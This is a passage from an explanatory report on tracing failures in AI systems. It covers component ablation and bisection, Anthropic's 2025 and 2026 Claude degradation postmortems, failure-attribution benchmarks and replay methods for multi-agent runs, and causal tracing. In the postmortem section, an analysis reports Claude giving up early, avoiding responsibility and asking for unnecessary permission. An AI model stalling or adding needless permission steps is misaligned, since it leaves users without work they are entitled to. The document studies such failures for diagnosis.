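Nushi, Kamar and colleagues measured this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), using a system that wrote captions for photographs. The system had three trained parts. A detector listed words for what it recognised in the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then chose the caption that best fitted the picture.

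The researchers wanted to know which of the three parts to improve without first building better versions of them all. They paid online workers to correct a part's output by hand, for instance by deleting "kite" from the word list and adding "umbrella". They then fed the corrected output to the rest of the system, and other workers judged the resulting captions. They did this for 1,000 photographs.

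| Parts corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best part to improve. Even a perfect reranker would have been limited, because for 19.2 per cent of the photographs most workers found none of the ten available captions suitable.

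Some corrections made captions worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. With the list corrected, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. Correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1 per cent, slightly more than correcting objects and activities together did.

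Differences of about a point on 1,000 photographs could be chance, so the individual examples are better evidence of entanglement than these averages. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, which suggests the parts' effects were nearly additive overall. An engineer could have used the table to set priorities, but could still have been wrong about a particular photograph.

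The full set of corrections cost $1,850, so a company could afford to repeat the method. But the method needs a system with separate parts whose inputs and outputs people can read and correct. The shop's retrieved documents meet that condition, and test 4 is the same kind of experiment. A modern model that writes captions directly from pictures doesn't meet it, because there is no word list to correct.

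### Ablation and bisection

In practice, engineers can skip the full theory and look for a change that stops the failure. They can do this by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part at a time and checking whether the failure disappears. For example, they can replace the index with saved documents or run the assistant without its system prompt.

Changing one part at a time can mislead when parts interact. Suppose the shop's old model rambled, so someone added "Answer in one sentence" to the prompt. A new model obeys the line strictly and leaves out the condition that returned goods must be unused. The shop could test both models with and without the line:

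| | Prompt with the line | Prompt without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% correct | 85% correct |
| New model | 78% correct | 91% correct |

Restoring the old model fixes the failure, and so does deleting the line from the prompt, so either test alone would wrongly suggest that one part is faulty. The full table shows that the failure occurs only when the new model and the line are combined. The shop should probably delete the line, since it controls the prompt and the AI company may withdraw the old model. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, though. Old and new versions of five parts make 32, so it makes sense to try pairs only among the parts that changed recently.

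Bisection searches the history of changes instead of the parts. Suppose the assistant worked on 1 March, fails on 1 April, and went through 32 changes in between. Engineers rebuild it as it stood after the 16th change and test it. If that version fails, the change that caused the failure is among the first 16; otherwise, it is among the last 16. Each test halves the list, so five tests are enough to find the change. Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code, has a built-in command for this search.

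Engineers can use bisection without understanding the model, and any change can be a suspect, whether it affected the prompt, the index or the tool. But bisection depends on there being a single fault. Reiter proved that a new measurement can only eliminate suspects if there is one fault, but can also create new diagnoses if there are several. In one of his examples, a single measurement replaced all four diagnoses with four others, each involving three parts. If two of the shop's changes each do harm, undoing the one that bisection finds will leave the assistant faulty. Anthropic had this kind of trouble with overlapping faults in 2025. If two changes do harm only together, bisection will find the later one, and undoing it will stop the failure even though the earlier change was also part of the cause.

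Each step also takes many graded answers when the decline is small. To tell 87 per cent success from 90, engineers need about 1,770 graded answers for each version, or more than 10,000 for five versions and a healthy baseline. Even then, each faulty version has a 20 per cent chance of passing, which would send the search into the wrong half. Engineers need far fewer answers if they build the test from the conversations that went wrong. If the old version gets 90 per cent of those questions right and the new one 60 per cent, 29 answers per version give the same error rates. Before blaming a change, they should also retest the versions just before and after it with fresh questions.

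The shop can bisect only the changes it recorded and can reverse. It can restore last month's prompt and, if it kept a copy, last month's index, but it can't return the AI company's servers to their earlier state. So if every old version of the assistant now fails, the next step is to ask the company what changed.

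## Why did two declines in Claude's answers take weeks to trace?

Anthropic has twice investigated user complaints that its Claude models were getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers a decline in August and September 2025, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers another in March and April 2026. Both times the company found three overlapping faults. The 2025 faults were in the serving stack, while the 2026 faults were in the product layer, the software between the user and the model. The 2026 faults mainly affected Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs for developers. A business like the online shop, which calls a model directly through the AI company's programming interface (API), could have been affected by the 2025 faults but not the 2026 ones.

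### The serving faults of 2025

On 5 August 2025, some requests to the model Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 per cent, began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it for follow-up messages, while other users noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

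On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The error could affect Sonnet 4 and two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

#### The compiler bug

The remaining 2025 fault was in the step that picks each next token at random, according to the probabilities the model has assigned. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software first discards all but the most likely tokens, which together typically account for 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability. It has to sort the tokens to do this, which is complicated because the calculation is spread over many chips.

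In December 2024, engineers found that the software occasionally lost the most probable token when the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was zero. The model should always choose that token at zero temperature. The engineers added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits. The compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to make them faster. In a simplified example, one step records the best token's probability as 0.9012 and another rounds it to 0.9023. If the software searches for tokens with a probability of at least 0.9023, it will miss the best one.

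In late August 2025, Anthropic released new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug that affected the fast, approximate method the software used to find the most probable tokens. The method's mistakes should have affected only very unlikely tokens, where they do little harm. Instead, for some models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

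The bug appeared or disappeared depending on details that shouldn't have mattered, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers confirmed it on the model Haiku 3.5. They couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code there as a precaution. They later switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

### The Claude Code faults of 2026

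Claude Code has a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the medium setting had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. A message in the program told users about the change, but most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent.

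The next fault concerned the model's record of its own reasoning. Claude Code normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model on every turn, including the reasoning behind each action. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but the text drops out of the cache if the user is away for long enough. On 26 March, the company released a change meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code discard it on every later turn too. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

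On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Engineers later tested the prompt by removing lines, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 when this line was included. Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation or its margin of error, but deleting the line had almost no downside, so weak evidence was enough to justify it.

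### When each fault began and ended

Anthropic gives dates for the start and repair of each fault, but few for the stages in between. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Fault | Introduced | Suspected | Localised | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August 2025 | First complaints in early August; investigation in late August | By 4 September | From 4 September; on all platforms by 18 September |
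| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | By 29 August | By 29 August for Opus; by 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1 by 29 August; Sonnet 4 on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September | By 4 September for Haiku 3.5; by 12 September for Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | A known change | 7 April |
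| Caching bug | 26 March 2026 | No date given | By 10 April, after more than a week | 10 April |
| Limit on length | 16 April 2026 | No date given | By 20 April | 20 April |

### What delayed each stage

#### Detection

Users complained early in both cases, but some users always complain, and Anthropic says that in both years it couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that claims that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Overall scores were little help with the routing error, because detecting a fault in 0.8 per cent of requests can take hundreds of thousands of graded answers.

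Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 were noisy, and they also missed damage because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a line with a syntax error, reads the error message and corrects the line still passes a coding test, even though the user has waited longer and perhaps lost some trust. Anthropic's canary releases didn't reveal the damage either.

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran without a break would never trigger it. Anthropic describes such sessions as a corner case. 6keZbCECT2uB, a user on the forum Hacker News, objected that resuming a session after hours or days was an ordinary way to work.

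#### Localisation

The 2025 faults caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the traffic. Undoing the change would only have reduced the routing error to its earlier level anyway, because the fault had begun more than three weeks before.

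Comparing answers across platforms would have helped, because misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Google's cloud service and the other two faults didn't affect outside platforms at all. A customer who asked the same questions on Google's service and through Anthropic's API could have gathered evidence that the model itself was sound.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricts engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so staff often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. In early April 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, asked Hacker News users to submit theirs. One user sent five sessions. Cherny found that all of them had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default effort setting as the cause. He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide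 how much to reason, because the turns with invented facts contained no reasoning. The user switched the feature off and reported similarly poor results.

The caching bug was still active at the time of that exchange, but two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, employees could test even a public build without seeing what customers saw.

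By contrast, *Incident History*, a copy of Anthropic's status notices, lists an API fault in April 2026 that lasted just under ten hours. It affected only requests for output in a prescribed structure, which probably made it much easier to find.

#### Diagnosis and correction

Anthropic at first diagnosed only part of the problem, so its early repairs fixed only part of it. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice from 29 August in which Anthropic blamed a software rollout for poor answers from Opus 4.1. The company had already reversed the rollout for that model and was reversing it for Opus 4. The dates match those of the corrupted output, which continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, described the compiler bug as resolved on 9 September, but added Opus 3 to the affected models three days later.

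Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, so it did not have to search for the cause. The change lasted 34 days because the company first tried to make the setting more visible, and only later decided that the change was a mistake.

### Whether the 2025 remedies were too narrow

In 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations that would more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use. It also promised better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy, and added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process.

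These remedies suited the serving stack. A test that sends questions straight to the API bypasses Claude Code, so it could not have found any of the 2026 faults. The 2025 work may still have helped, because Anthropic says it could immediately confirm in 2026 that the API and the servers behind it were unaffected, though it doesn't explain how. But Anthropic still had to search the product layer, where its tests were weaker.

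The remedies were therefore too narrow. Anthropic had learned in 2025 that users could notice damage its evaluations missed, and that was just as true of Claude Code. Its 2026 promises cover much of the gap:

- More employees will use the exact public build.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with ablations of individual lines.
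- Any change that might lower intelligence will have a trial period and a gradual release.
- Automated code review will have access to more of the related code. In a retrospective test with that access, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

The public-build rule should help most with faults like the caching bug, provided employees also use the product as customers do, including leaving sessions open overnight.

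### Users' criticism and Anthropic's reply

Many users thought Anthropic had been slow to admit the problems. A blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (September 2025), demanded change logs, the percentages of misrouted requests and exact release times. Eight days later, Anthropic published a post-mortem with percentages and dates but not full logs.

Users reacted more angrily in 2026. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the Claude Code problems had specific technical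 causes, which it had documented in full. It also told Axios that the lower effort setting had nothing to do with computing constraints (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026).

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. When it lowered the effort setting, it knowingly accepted slightly worse results for faster ones, so the claim is true only if "models" excludes the product's settings. The change doesn't show that Anthropic was rationing computing power, since users had complained about long waits and high token use.

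Anthropic wrote both post-mortems, and outsiders can't check most of their claims without its server logs. The most detailed outside evidence comes from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and that the symptoms she found closely match Anthropic's three causes. One of her measures was how often Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that this rose from zero to about ten times a day after early March, which fits the change in effort.

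Her other dates fit the three changes less well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Laurenzo found that from late February, before any of the three changes, Claude read fewer files before making edits. Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Claude Code had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning. That could explain an apparent fall in reasoning, but not a fall in the number of files read. Adaptive thinking had become the default on 9 February, early enough to have contributed, but Anthropic doesn't discuss it in the post-mortem.

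## Can the step at which an agent went wrong be found?

The faults in Claude's servers and in Claude Code affected many conversations, so engineers could look for what the bad ones had in common. But when an agent fails a single long task, its developers may have only the record of that run. The record can contain dozens of steps, such as a web search, a call to a refund tool or a message from one agent to another, and often nothing looks wrong until the end. Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused the failure. Most research on it concerns multi-agent systems, where several language-model agents share a task and take different roles, such as planner, searcher and checker.

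### What counts as the decisive step

Suppose the online shop asks such a team what share of its March sales it refunded. The run has six steps:

1. The planner divides up the work.
2. The searcher fetches February's refund total instead of March's.
3. The writer copies the figure into a table.
4. The checker, whose job is to compare each figure with its source, approves the table.
5. The calculator divides the figure by March's sales.
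6. The planner reports the wrong percentage.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The steps before it stay as they were, and the later ones adjust to the correction. Correcting either the search or the check would have made this run succeed, so the decisive error is step 2, the earlier of the two.

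Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. The run could still succeed after step 2, because the checker was there to catch such mistakes. The answer is step 4, when the checker approves the table, because no other agent has that job. The condition is almost impossible to meet literally, since the calculator might still notice the wrong month by luck. In practice, the label depends on which agent was responsible for catching the mistake.

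*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, defining the answer as a list of faulty agents, each with its own set of faulty steps. Steps 2 and 4 could therefore both be included. Step 5 probably wouldn't be, because the calculator correctly added up the figures it was given, one of which was wrong.

The shop should choose the definition that suits the repair it can make. If the searcher often confuses months, knowing about step 2 is more useful. If some searches will always go wrong, the shop needs a better checker and should start with step 4. A method that identified step 2 would be right by Zhang and colleagues' definition but wrong by Chen and colleagues', so scores on their two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

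### The first results

Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Software assembled all of these systems except Magentic-One, which was built by hand. Magentic-One's runs had up to 130 steps, while the other systems' runs had at most 10. Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the failures, a combined 27 minutes or so per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

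Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to find the same agents and steps in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, called binary search, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Binary search works like bisection, except that the model guesses which half to keep instead of testing it.

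Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent at fault, and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. Reading step by step was the best method for finding the step, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. These figures are averages over both kinds of system, with and without access to the task's correct answer. On Magentic-One, the best method found the step 8.77 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods scored close to zero.

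The methods came close to the right step more often than they found it exactly. On Magentic-One, the whole-log method came within five steps 43 per cent of the time, which would at least leave an engineer less to read. The reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o. These models are now old, and later results are higher.

### Recording what each agent received

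Some of the early difficulty came from the logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not all the input it received, such as its instructions and the messages the system passed on. If the calculator uses February's total, its output doesn't show whether it misread the table or received the wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of Who&When's failures from the outputs alone.

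TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs, includes the agents' inputs. GPT-4o, using a tool to look up individual steps in the record, identified the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54 and 17 per cent. The model was the same in both tests, so the gain came from the fuller records. Keeping such records would be an easy improvement for the shop, although they would also hold more of its customers' data.

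Early mistakes remained hard to find. Most of the decisive steps in Magentic-One's runs came in the first third of the run, but GPT-4o found only 8 per cent of these, compared with 52 per cent of those in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a search based on it fails much later.

### Tracing errors and training models to find them

One remedy is to reconstruct how the error spread from step to step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EMFA that starts from the step where the failure became visible. In the shop's run, that is step 6, which gave the wrong percentage. EMFA uses a language model to work out which steps used information from which others, and follows those links back through the calculation and the table to the search. It then works forward, marking where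 an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where any step corrected it.

EMFA also looks for loops, such as agents that keep repeating a failed search, because no single piece of wrong information explains them. Each of EMFA's two searches proposes at most two candidates. The language model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed. Liao and colleagues call this counterfactual verification, but the model only predicts the effect of a correction, and nobody reruns the agents to test it.

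Other developers train a model for the task. Ordinary failed runs have no labels showing which step was faulty, so AgenTracer creates labelled runs by planting faults at known steps and by rerunning failures with corrections. Jiang and colleagues' model, ASCon, turns the text of each step into a list of numbers and combines it with information from the steps before and after. It processes earlier and later steps separately, because earlier steps show whether an action was reasonable and later ones show its consequences. It then adds a summary of what the same agent did elsewhere in the run and gives each step a probability of being faulty.

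Liao and colleagues compare several methods on Who&When without giving the methods the correct answer to the task. GraphTracer, also in the table, is another trained model, and CHIEF uses a graph of causes.

| Method | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, hand-built system | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
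| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| GraphTracer | 69.7% | 28.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

This is a large improvement since 2025, and most of it doesn't depend on a newer model, because EMFA also used GPT-4o. EMFA found fewer of the right steps with three newer open models than with GPT-4o. The ranking of the best methods is uncertain, because EMFA leads CHIEF by only two of the 58 hand-built runs, and many of the other figures come from papers by the methods' own developers. EMFA also contains rules about responsibility, such as whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out, so part of its score may come from sharing the annotators' conventions.

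On a different collection, TracerTraj, ASCon found the right step in 63.3 per cent of cases, compared with 32.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with an ordinary prompt. This doesn't show that ASCon is better than EMFA, which was tested on different runs with different labels. Training a model for this task also doesn't guarantee better results. AgenTracer was trained for it but found the right step in only 22.4 per cent of cases in the same test, fewer than DeepSeek.

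### Labels that are easy to guess or hard to agree on

A high score can also come from a quirk of the benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that the way errors were planted in one benchmark, ALFAgent, left no written reasoning after the faulty step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7 per cent of the time, without comparing the steps.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested similar shortcuts on Who&When. On the automatically generated systems, always naming the first step is right 15.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one published method (15.1 per cent). But the best published method scored 51.6 per cent, so the shortcut doesn't explain the recent gains.

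Annotators do not always agree on which agent or step to label as the fault. Before discussion, TraceElephant's annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled 536 failures, and all three chose the same step in 74 per cent of them. When a method's answer differs from the label, it may therefore be another good answer.

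Engineers may not need the exact step to begin a diagnosis. *VERSE* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that reading the record reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than it reveals which step failed. It concludes that finding the step requires running something, not just reading the record.

### Replaying the run with a correction

Counterfactual replay directly tests whether a suspected step caused the failure. Engineers restore everything to its state just before that step, replace the agent's action with a corrected one, and let the agent continue. *DoVer* (2025) treats a claim about which step caused a failure as a hypothesis to test this way, and *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest corrections that turn a failure into a success.

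Chen and colleagues added a limited form of replay to their method, which raised the share of correctly identified steps only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. They watched just the three steps after each correction, so they didn't learn whether the task would have succeeded.

The main difficulty is that agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a failed task may succeed on a second attempt without any repair. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once. A success after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the corrected step was at fault, unless one knows how often the agent would have succeeded without the correction.

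In an experiment on 536 failures, all from web tasks, restarting the whole task up to three times rescued 6.9 per cent. A single replay from a suspicious step, with an instruction suited to the symptom, rescued 20.2 per cent. Replays from a random step rescued 3.7 per cent and replays from the last step 1.3 per cent. Neither of these included such an instruction, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of step and how much from the instruction.

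One of their cases shows how a rerun can succeed without repairing anything. The task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, but the pages the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. On a rerun, the system used general knowledge of the weather to give an answer of 30 per cent, which the benchmark marked correct.

#### Replay with a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, borrow a control from medicine. They replay the run several times with the corrected action and several times with the agent's original action at the same step. Their measure, causal repair, is the difference:

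causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action.

Canale and Soulis ran their tests in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. Software checks the final refunds to the cent. They chose 62 failed runs in which the agent rarely succeeded when restarted at its first irreversible action. Even so, restarting from a random step and keeping the original action succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, a developer who accepted any correction after one successful rerun would accept a useless correction more than a quarter of the time. Requiring two successes in three reruns would still accept 19 per cent of useless corrections.

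Thirteen recent models read the failed runs, and each proposed one step to correct and a new action for that step. Grok 4.7 did best. Its corrections led to success 55.8 per cent of the time, a causal repair score of 51.3 points. The lowest score was 32.3 points. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

In one 44-step run, the agent owed a customer compensation and sent an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five tries, against one in five with the original email. Two models had the agent look up an order it had skipped at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five tries, against none without the correction. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed all five tries, although it had succeeded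 in three of five with the original amount.

This run had at least two steps where a correction helped, and a benchmark that accepts only one step per run would have counted the other as a wrong answer. The size of each effect is uncertain because there were only five tries. If the true success rate is near one half, chance alone can easily shift the measured difference in success rate by 30 percentage points.

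Choosing the same step as other models and being able to repair it turned out to be different skills. GPT-6 Astra would have come first if Canale and Soulis had scored each model by how often it chose the step most popular with the others, but it came eighth in causal repair. Skill at explaining failures also did not always carry over to preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 30.6 points when it had to step in during the run, without knowing whether the run would fail.

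#### Restoring the original conditions

Replay also depends on restoring the earlier state exactly. Canale and Soulis reran every recorded action and checked that each response matched the recorded one before they changed anything, which they could do because their back office is a simulation. Luan and colleagues fed recorded responses back to the agents up to the suspected step, then let them use the live web. In one case, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered the first time.

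*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises earlier replay studies for not measuring how faithfully they restored the run. In the shop, engineers can't undo a real refund to see what the agent would have done otherwise. To replay the run, they would need a copy of the order database from that moment and the stubbed refund tool from the earlier tests.

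### A repair that works for one agent may not help another

The decisive step also depends on which model finishes the task. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed runs by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in a text-based simulation of household chores. They collected possible one-step corrections and tested which helped most when the same model continued the run and which helped most when the larger Qwen2.5-14B took over.

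In one run, the best correction for the small model was to go to the fridge at the start, but for the larger model it was to do so at step 20, because the larger model would have succeeded from the start without help. Across 60 failures, choosing corrections by the larger model's results instead of the small model's own lowered the small model's chance of success by 25 percentage points. Even testing each correction 20 times with the larger model was no more useful than testing it twice with the small one.

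The loss was smaller on simulated shopping tasks, at about 7 points of reward, and on customer-service tasks, at about 3 points, though the choice of correction mattered little on the latter. Engineers should still test a correction with the agent that will use it. If they change the agent's model, the decisive steps they found in old failures may no longer be the right ones.

Asking a model to imagine the correction, as EMFA does, avoids replaying the run but can go badly wrong. Liao and Liang asked a reasoning model to choose corrections from the logs of failed household tasks, selected because some correction was known to help. The agent did 53 points worse with the model's choices than with choices based on the agent's own trials. The log didn't show what was inside the closed containers, so the model couldn't know which one to open.

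### Failures without a single decisive step

Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose the shop's searcher fetches the wrong month's refunds and the calculator also divides by the wrong sales total. Correcting only one of these mistakes still leaves a wrong percentage, so replaying the run with one step corrected at a time finds no decisive error. Engineers have to find the smallest sets of steps that produce the right answer when corrected together, much as Reiter's method looks for minimal sets of suspect components.

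*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) tested this on 90 artificial cases. Replaying single steps never found all the smallest sets of steps responsible for the failure, and replaying windows of several steps found them all in only 10 per cent of cases. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. A run of 60 steps has 1,770 pairs of steps, and testing each pair five times would take 8,850 replays.

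*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, to divide responsibility between steps that interact. The rule averages how much each correction adds over every possible order of making the corrections. In the example, correcting either step alone adds nothing, and then correcting the other raises success from 0 to 100 per cent, so each step gets 50 percentage points. So far, the method has only been shown to work on synthetic cases with known causes.

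Most failures may have no clear decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of failures on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, though the share varies with the agent and the task. Canale and Soulis got much better results, but on failures they had selected for being repeatable, after excluding runs that reached the step limit.

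Many runs together may show which agent to improve even when single runs don't give a clear answer. On Magentic-One, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the largest number of decisive errors overall, although they were usually wrong about the step in any particular run.

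## Can a failure be located inside the model?

Tests on the shop's assistant may show that the model itself is at fault, and a replay may show the step where it went wrong. Engineers at the AI company will then want to know which part of the model to repair. Researchers have several ways to narrow the search, but the engineers can't pinpoint a faulty part the way a plant engineer can pinpoint a faulty valve.

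### What "inside" can mean

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, so a failure might be located in one layer or a few neighbouring ones. Each layer produces lists of numbers called activations for every token, and a probe in a monitor cascade uses these same activations.

The failure might also correspond to a direction in those activations, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across them. If flattering answers differ from plain ones mainly along one direction, engineers can measure how far an answer lies along it. They can also add or subtract the pattern while the model runs, which researchers call steering.

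A 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research series, explains the theory behind this. Networks seem to represent concepts, or features, as directions in the space of their activations. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so a model can hold more features than its activations have dimensions. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. People or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

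Finally, the source of the failure might be the training examples that taught the model the behaviour. These lie outside the weights, but the company can remove them and retrain the model.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
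2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The effect of that one place is

indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted with one place restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted).

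Suppose the probability is 92 per cent in the clean run, close to zero in the corrupted run and 60 per cent in the restored run. Restoring that place recovers about 65 per cent of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a map of the places that matter.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, and little came from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, a 2024 reproduction, found the pattern less stable.

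To test whether they had found where the model stores a fact, Meng and colleagues edited its weights. Their method, ROME, treats the feed-forward part of one middle layer as a lookup table and changes it so that "Space Needle" retrieves "Paris". On a standard test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. They also report that the edits carried over to reworded questions and left other facts intact.

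#### Why the traced layer isn't the best place to edit

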